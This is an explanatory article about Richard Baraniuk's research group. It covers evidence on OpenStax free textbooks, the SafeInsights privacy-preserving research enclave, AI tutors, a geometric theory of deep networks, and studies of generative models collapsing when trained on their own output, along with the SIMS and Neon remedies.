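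OpenStax also claims some credit for a wider change in textbook prices. According to its impact page, prices rose in step with tuition until 2012 and then flattened. That is hard to reconcile with the federal price index, which rose 40.6% between 2011 and 2018, according to Physics Today. Rice's anniversary announcement says prices began to fall in 2018, which fits the index better. By then students could also rent books or buy cheaper digital editions, so free textbooks were not the only pressure on publishers.

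### Do students learn more?

Virginia Clinton and Shafiq Khan compared open textbooks with commercial ones in a 2019 meta-analysis. Across 22 comparisons covering about 100,000 college students, those with open textbooks did no better or worse, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. In 11 comparisons with about 79,000 students, the odds of withdrawing from the course were 29% lower with an open textbook.

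Few of the pooled studies assigned students to a textbook at random. An instructor who switches to an open book may also change the teaching or the exams, and students who notice a free textbook in the course catalogue may differ from those who don't.

Baraniuk made a different criticism with three Rice colleagues, Phillip Grimaldi, Debshila Basu Mallick and Andrew Waters, also in 2019. They argued that a free textbook should mainly help students who would otherwise have had none, but that most studies average over the whole class. Suppose one student in ten would have gone without, and having the book raises that student's results by half a standard deviation. The class average then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, and a study would need over 6,000 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The argument is sound, though a publisher of free textbooks also has an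 interest in explaining why studies find no benefit. Researchers could settle the question by measuring who lacks the book and looking at those students separately.

OpenStax's own examples are weaker. It reports on its impact page that Algebra 1 passing rates in Spring, a school district near Houston, rose by 16 points after schools adopted its curriculum. This was the largest rise among the area's big districts, but without a comparison group it's impossible to tell how much of it came from the curriculum.

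### SafeInsights

Better studies need detailed records of how students work, but the companies and schools that hold those records have good reasons not to share them. In April 2024 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, awarded OpenStax $90 million over five years to build SafeInsights, which is meant to work around this problem. SafeInsights is the agency's largest single investment in national research infrastructure for education and the largest research award in Rice's history, according to Rice University's *Rice's OpenStax awarded $90M to lead first-of-its-kind NSF research hub*. Baraniuk leads it, and J.P. Slavinsky is its executive director.

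SafeInsights lets researchers analyse student records without obtaining a copy of the data, which they would normally request. A researcher writes a program in R, Python or SQL and tests it on made-up records. Staff at the organisation that holds the real records review the program and run it inside an enclave, a secured computer system that the records never leave. They then check the results and release only aggregates, such as totals and averages, typically for groups of at least 10 to 20 students. The principle is not new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* describes similar arrangements at the US Census Bureau and in North Carolina.

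The human check matters because averages can reveal an individual's score. Suppose a researcher asks for the average score of 20 students, which is 70, and then for the average without one of them, which is 71. Both groups are large enough to pass the size rule, but the totals are 1,400 and 1,349, so the missing student scored 51. A reviewer has to notice that the two requests can be combined. In EdSurge's *This $90M Education Research Project Is Banking on Data Privacy* (2024), John Verdi of the Future of Privacy Forum, one of the project's partners, stressed that even with good technical safeguards, researchers still have to decide how to use the system responsibly.

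The first version of SafeInsights was running by December 2025, but it did much less than the project had promised. Researchers could only study existing records. They could not run experiments that randomly give some students a different lesson, or combine records from several platforms in one study. The project planned to add both features, which are harder to build and are much of the reason the system exists. Following a pupil from middle-school algebra to college, for example, means linking records that different organisations hold. The guide for researchers also still had the placeholder "X-X weeks" for the expected waiting time.

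Access is free, except for computing costs in some studies. The science foundation remains the main funder, and the five years run until 2029. SafeInsights now lists Khan Academy, the online teaching nonprofit, among its partners. It also offers AI help with writing and reviewing programs, but people still make every decision.

### Textbooks and tutors in the age of AI

In 2017, OpenStax launched OpenStax Tutor, teaching software that used machine learning to adapt to each student. It announced the software's closure in 2022. Since then it has put its books into companies' products. Rice University announced in August 2024 that adults in the United States could search more than 70 OpenStax textbooks within Google's Gemini chatbot. In June 2025 it announced that Microsoft would use the books in Learning Zone, a teaching program for its Copilot+ computers.

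Google has also used OpenStax content to build Learn Your Way, an experimental program that uses AI to present lessons. Students who used it scored 11 points higher on a later test than students with a conventional digital reader, according to OpenStax's impact page. This compared two ways of presenting a lesson, so it does not show whether open textbooks are better than commercial ones.

Baraniuk's group has found that training AI tutors on what students say can make them less accurate. A good tutor can predict a student's mistakes, and this training is the obvious way to teach a language model to do so. In *The Student Data Paradox* (2024), Shashank Sonkar, Naiming Liu and Baraniuk trained models on dialogues between students and tutors. As the models learned to imitate students' misconceptions, they became worse at standard tests of reasoning and truthfulness.

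The three researchers then put a special marker before every student reply in the training data, so that the model could learn to distinguish imitating a student from answering correctly. Scores recovered substantially, but not fully. A developer could avoid the problem by using one model to imitate the student and another to teach, but would then have to run both.

*Learning Context*, a white paper by Liu, Bradford and colleagues that Baraniuk's group had released by February 2026, proposes giving the tutor more information about the student instead. The group would keep a lasting record of what each student knows and of the emotional, social and cultural factors that affect learning. AI programs could read the record through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to outside data, so a new tutor wouldn't have to start from nothing. The group plans to try this on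 OpenStax's platform and do the research inside SafeInsights' enclaves.

That plan requires testing a new kind of tutor through experiments, which SafeInsights could not yet run in its first version. The plan also raises a privacy problem that the enclaves don't solve. They protect students by releasing only results about groups, but a personal tutor needs an individual student's record, which would include feelings and background as well as test scores.

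## Deep learning theory and generative models trained on their own output

The neural networks that Baraniuk's group used to reconstruct images had little theory behind them. He and Randall Balestriero, later of Brown University, then developed a geometric account of what such networks compute. They described it in *Mad Max* (2018), and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) reviews the research that followed from it.

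A deep network performs simple calculations in a long sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed function. The most common function is $\max(0,u)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs match a set of examples.

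A very small network of this kind might compute

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1).$$

Below 0, both terms are 0, so the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, so the output is $x$. Above 1, the output is $x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$. The slope is 0, then 1, then −1, and the three pieces join without gaps. Each piece is affine, which means it multiplies the input by one constant and adds another. A continuous function made of such pieces is an affine spline.

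Larger networks do the same in more dimensions. A 64 × 64 photograph is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each weighted sum in the first layer divides that space in two along a flat boundary. Together the boundaries cut the space into regions. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend wherever they cross earlier ones. Inside any one region $\omega$, however, the whole network reduces to

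$$f(x) = A_\omega x + c_\omega,$$

no matter how many layers it has.

### What the regions explain

Much of this theory concerns tricks that engineers had already found by trial and error. One is the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and makes deep networks much easier to train. Training moves downhill on a surface that represents the network's error. For these networks, if the error is a sum of squares, the surface consists of quadratic pieces, some shaped like round bowls and others like long, narrow ravines where progress is slow. Rudolf Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that skip connections limit how narrow the ravines can get, which ordinary layers do not.

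Another trick is batch normalisation, which rescales each weighted sum using its average and spread over the current batch of training examples. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that this pulls the region boundaries towards the training data, even before training starts, so the network has more pieces near the data it has to fit.

The regions also help explain "grokking", in which a network acquires a useful property long after it has fitted its training examples. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and kept training it for about 37 times longer than it needed to fit the training examples. In the part of the space they plotted, half the regions disappeared and most of the rest moved to the borders between digits. Small changes to a training image then had less effect on the output, which made the network harder to fool.

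Nobody knows why the regions move so late. Grokking also conflicts with batch normalisation, because grokking depends on the boundaries moving away from the training data, while batch normalisation pulls them towards it. The theory does not yet explain why networks do well on examples they have never seen. It only partly covers transformers, the networks behind chatbots. Most of a transformer's parameters are in layers that the theory can describe, but its other steps are not piecewise affine.

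The most practical result concerns generative models, programs trained on examples to produce new data of the same kind. Such a generator turns a random point into, for example, a picture of a face, and it stretches some regions of its input space more than others. Balestriero and colleagues give the stretching factor as $\sqrt{\det(A_\omega^\top A_\omega)}$. Drawing more points from the most-stretched regions spreads the output evenly over the faces the generator can make. With one well-known generator, this produced 41% more male faces without retraining. Drawing more points from the least-stretched regions instead favours typical, high-quality pictures over unusual ones. Many developers favour typical pictures by other means, and doing so turned out to have a hidden drawback.

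The US Navy's research office paid for some of this work, in part through a project Baraniuk led on the foundations of deep learning.

### Three self-consuming loops

Baraniuk told Futurism in 2023 that his group's next subject came from a chance remark. About a year and a half earlier, an industry researcher passing the group's poster at a conference had said that the internet would soon hold more synthetic images than real ones. Synthetic data is data produced by a generative model. Developers create a self-consuming loop if they train new models on synthetic data and then train further models on the output of those models.

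In July 2023, Baraniuk and seven co-authors posted *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024), a study of the loops that form when generative models train on their own output. They presented it at a major machine-learning conference the next year. The paper named the resulting loss of quality or diversity Model Autophagy Disorder. Autophagy means self-eating, and the abbreviation alludes to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. Other researchers call much the same thing model collapse. The group found pictures from older generators in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the loop was already more than hypothetical.

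You can see the problem in the simplest generative model, a bell curve. Draw ten values from a curve with variance 1, fit a new curve to them, draw ten values from the new curve, and repeat. The usual way to fit is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the ten values most probable. But ten values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small, by a factor of 0.9 on average. After ten generations the expected variance is

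$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

about a third of what it was. The mean drifts too, typically by about 0.3 standard deviations at the first refit.

Dividing by nine instead of ten when computing the variance removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that in any one run the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The expected variance stays at 1 only because the variance rises enormously in a few rare runs. Bias does speed up the collapse, though, and *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) presents a way to slow it by reducing bias in deep generative models.

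In practice, people rarely train on a random sample of a model's output. They pick the best-looking images or use a setting that makes the model produce more typical ones. For the bell curve, this amounts to drawing from a narrower curve. If each generation samples with 70% of the fitted variance, the expected variance falls to 63% of its previous value each time and is about 1% of the original after ten generations.

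The group's experiments with image generators showed the same pattern. In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first is trained only on its predecessors' output. The group trained StyleGAN2, a face generator, on 70,000 photographs and each successor on 70,000 generated faces. Faint cross-hatching in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. The group also trained a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing random noise step by step, on 60,000 handwritten digits. By the tenth generation, the generated digits were illegible.

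Favouring good-looking samples kept the digits legible but left almost no variation within each of the ten. Baraniuk told Futurism that the faces converged into "basically the same person".

The synthetic augmentation loop keeps the original real data and adds synthetic data. In the face experiment, all 70,000 photographs stayed in the training set while the pool of synthetic faces grew by 70,000 with each generation. Quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly.

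In the fresh data loop, each generation trains on new real data as well as synthetic data. The group tested this with bell curves in 100 dimensions and with the digit generator, which received 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic digits each time. The error settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. In the bell-curve simulations, a modest amount of synthetic data helped, because it carried information from real data that earlier models had seen. Too much made the results worse, and favouring typical samples lowered the amount that could be added without harm.

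Those limits came from bell curves, so a company can't use them to determine how much synthetic data its own image generator can tolerate. Baraniuk said in 2023 that "there absolutely is a threshold for every model" but that finding it for commercial systems was still a research problem. In the same interview, he advised users not to turn off watermarks, the hidden marks that let developers identify synthetic images and discard them. He qualified this advice because a watermark is itself an artifact, and repeated training might amplify it as it had amplified the cross-hatching.

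Baraniuk gave his strongest warning in *Breaking MAD*, a 2024 Rice University press release. He said one "doomsday scenario" was that MAD could "poison the data quality and diversity of the entire internet", but only if the process went uncontrolled for many generations. The headline, "Generative AI could break the internet", left out that condition. He also thought unforeseen consequences were inevitable even in the near term. These warnings concern the quality of data and of the systems that learn from it, not other risks from AI.

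### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

Developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two policies. Each generation's synthetic data either replaced all earlier data, including the original data, or was added to it.

They first tried this with small language models trained on children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Part of the benefit might have come from having more data, so they also tested a training set that grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

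They also proved a result for linear regression, extending an analysis by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. If the first model's squared error is $E$, then after $n$ generations it is

$$nE \ \text{ with replacement, and } \ E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65E \ \text{ with accumulation.}$$

After a hundred generations, the squared error is a hundred times the original in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. In the second case, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as the first batch's did.

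This policy closely resembles the synthetic augmentation loop. In their face experiment, Baraniuk's group had also kept every real photograph and every earlier batch of synthetic faces, yet they reported that the models went MAD. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, traced much of the dispute to definitions. The error in the face experiment roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Baraniuk's group counted the doubling as a failure. Gerstgrasser's group defined collapse as error that grows without limit, so they counted the same result as a success. (Schaeffer worked on both critical papers.) Across 28 papers, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse.

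Some of the disagreement is about results as well as words. Accumulation worked very well for the language models, and it kept the error roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a face generator it only slowed the damage, as the error kept rising slowly and the faces lost details such as glasses. On images, the two groups' findings are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The language result is more encouraging, but the largest language model had only 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

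Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most publicised forms of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of old data. Meta's training data, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third. Schaeffer and colleagues do take seriously the danger that models will lose the rare cases in the data.

*Context Collapse* (2026) similarly concludes in its survey of the research that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophe, but that synthetic data still causes problems as developers scale up. It cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a synthetic share of just 0.1% can stop a model from improving further. Baraniuk's doomsday scenario therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their real data, but a gradual loss of variety or slower progress remains plausible.

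### Steering away from synthetic data

Baraniuk's group soon changed its own advice. The MAD paper had warned developers to be wary of synthetic training data. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, proposed using it as an example of what to avoid. They developed the method, SIMS, with Shruti Agarwal and John Collomosse of the software company Adobe. It has four steps:

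1. Train a diffusion model on real images.
2. Use it to generate a set of synthetic images.
3. Train a copy of the model further on those synthetic images alone, which makes the copy worse.
4. When generating new images, run both models at every step and move away from the copy's answer.

If $s_r$ is the original model's suggested change to the image and $s_s$ is the copy's, SIMS uses

$$s = s_r - \omega(s_s - s_r),$$

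where $\omega$ sets how hard to steer. Suppose the original model would brighten a pixel by 5 units and the copy by 6. With $\omega = 0.7$, SIMS brightens it by 4.3. The copy exaggerates the original's mistakes, so moving the opposite way should correct some of them.

The group measured success with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score means a closer match. On ImageNet-512, a standard collection of photographs, the original model scored 2.56. Training it further on 1.5 million of its own images raised the score to 6.07. Using the same images for SIMS lowered it to 1.73.

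SIMS runs two models, which doubles the computation for each image unless the second runs for only some of the steps. A close competitor, Autoguidance, steers away from a smaller, less trained model and needs no synthetic data. Autoguidance scored 1.34 on ImageNet-512 with a base model of the same size. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, SIMS scored better, with 0.92 against Autoguidance's 1.01.

The group also tested whether SIMS could prevent MAD over 100 generations, using a two-dimensional bell curve and a fixed set of 1,000 real points. The table shows the long-run error divided by the first-generation error, so 1 means no deterioration.

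| Synthetic points added to the real data | Ordinary training | SIMS |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.013 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.078 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.204 |

SIMS prevented nearly all of the deterioration with up to about 250 synthetic points, but only limited it with more. Alemohammad and colleagues call SIMS the first method to prevent MAD without outside information, but the evidence for long loops comes from this toy problem. Their tests with contaminated image datasets stopped at the second generation. In those tests, SIMS still improved on the original model when synthetic images numbered up to about 60% of the real ones for small pictures of objects and animals, and up to about 20% for faces.

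In its successor, *Neon*, Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025) apply the same reversal to the model's weights. They train a copy briefly on synthetic images, see how each weight has changed, and move the original's weights in the opposite direction. This leaves a single model that runs at normal speed. On ImageNet-256, Neon improved the FID of a strong generator from 1.28 to 1.02, a record at the time, with 0.36% more training computation. That run used 750,000 synthetic images, but 1,000 were enough to reach 1.05.

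Neon works because image generators usually favour typical images, the same bias that did so much harm in the self-consuming loops. Further training on their own output exaggerates this bias, and reversing the change restores some of the variety. However, individual images become slightly less faithful as variety increases. When the three researchers replaced the synthetic images with artificially corrupted photographs, Neon brought no improvement, which supports their explanation.

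The method could also reduce the need for real data. A model trained on 30,000 real images and then adjusted with Neon scored 1.87, almost matching the 1.85 of a model trained on 50,000. But Alemohammad and colleagues could prove that the reversal helps only when the original model is already good and its sampling favours typical outputs. Their theory predicts that if sampling favours unusual outputs instead, Neon will make a good model worse and ordinary training on its own images will improve it.
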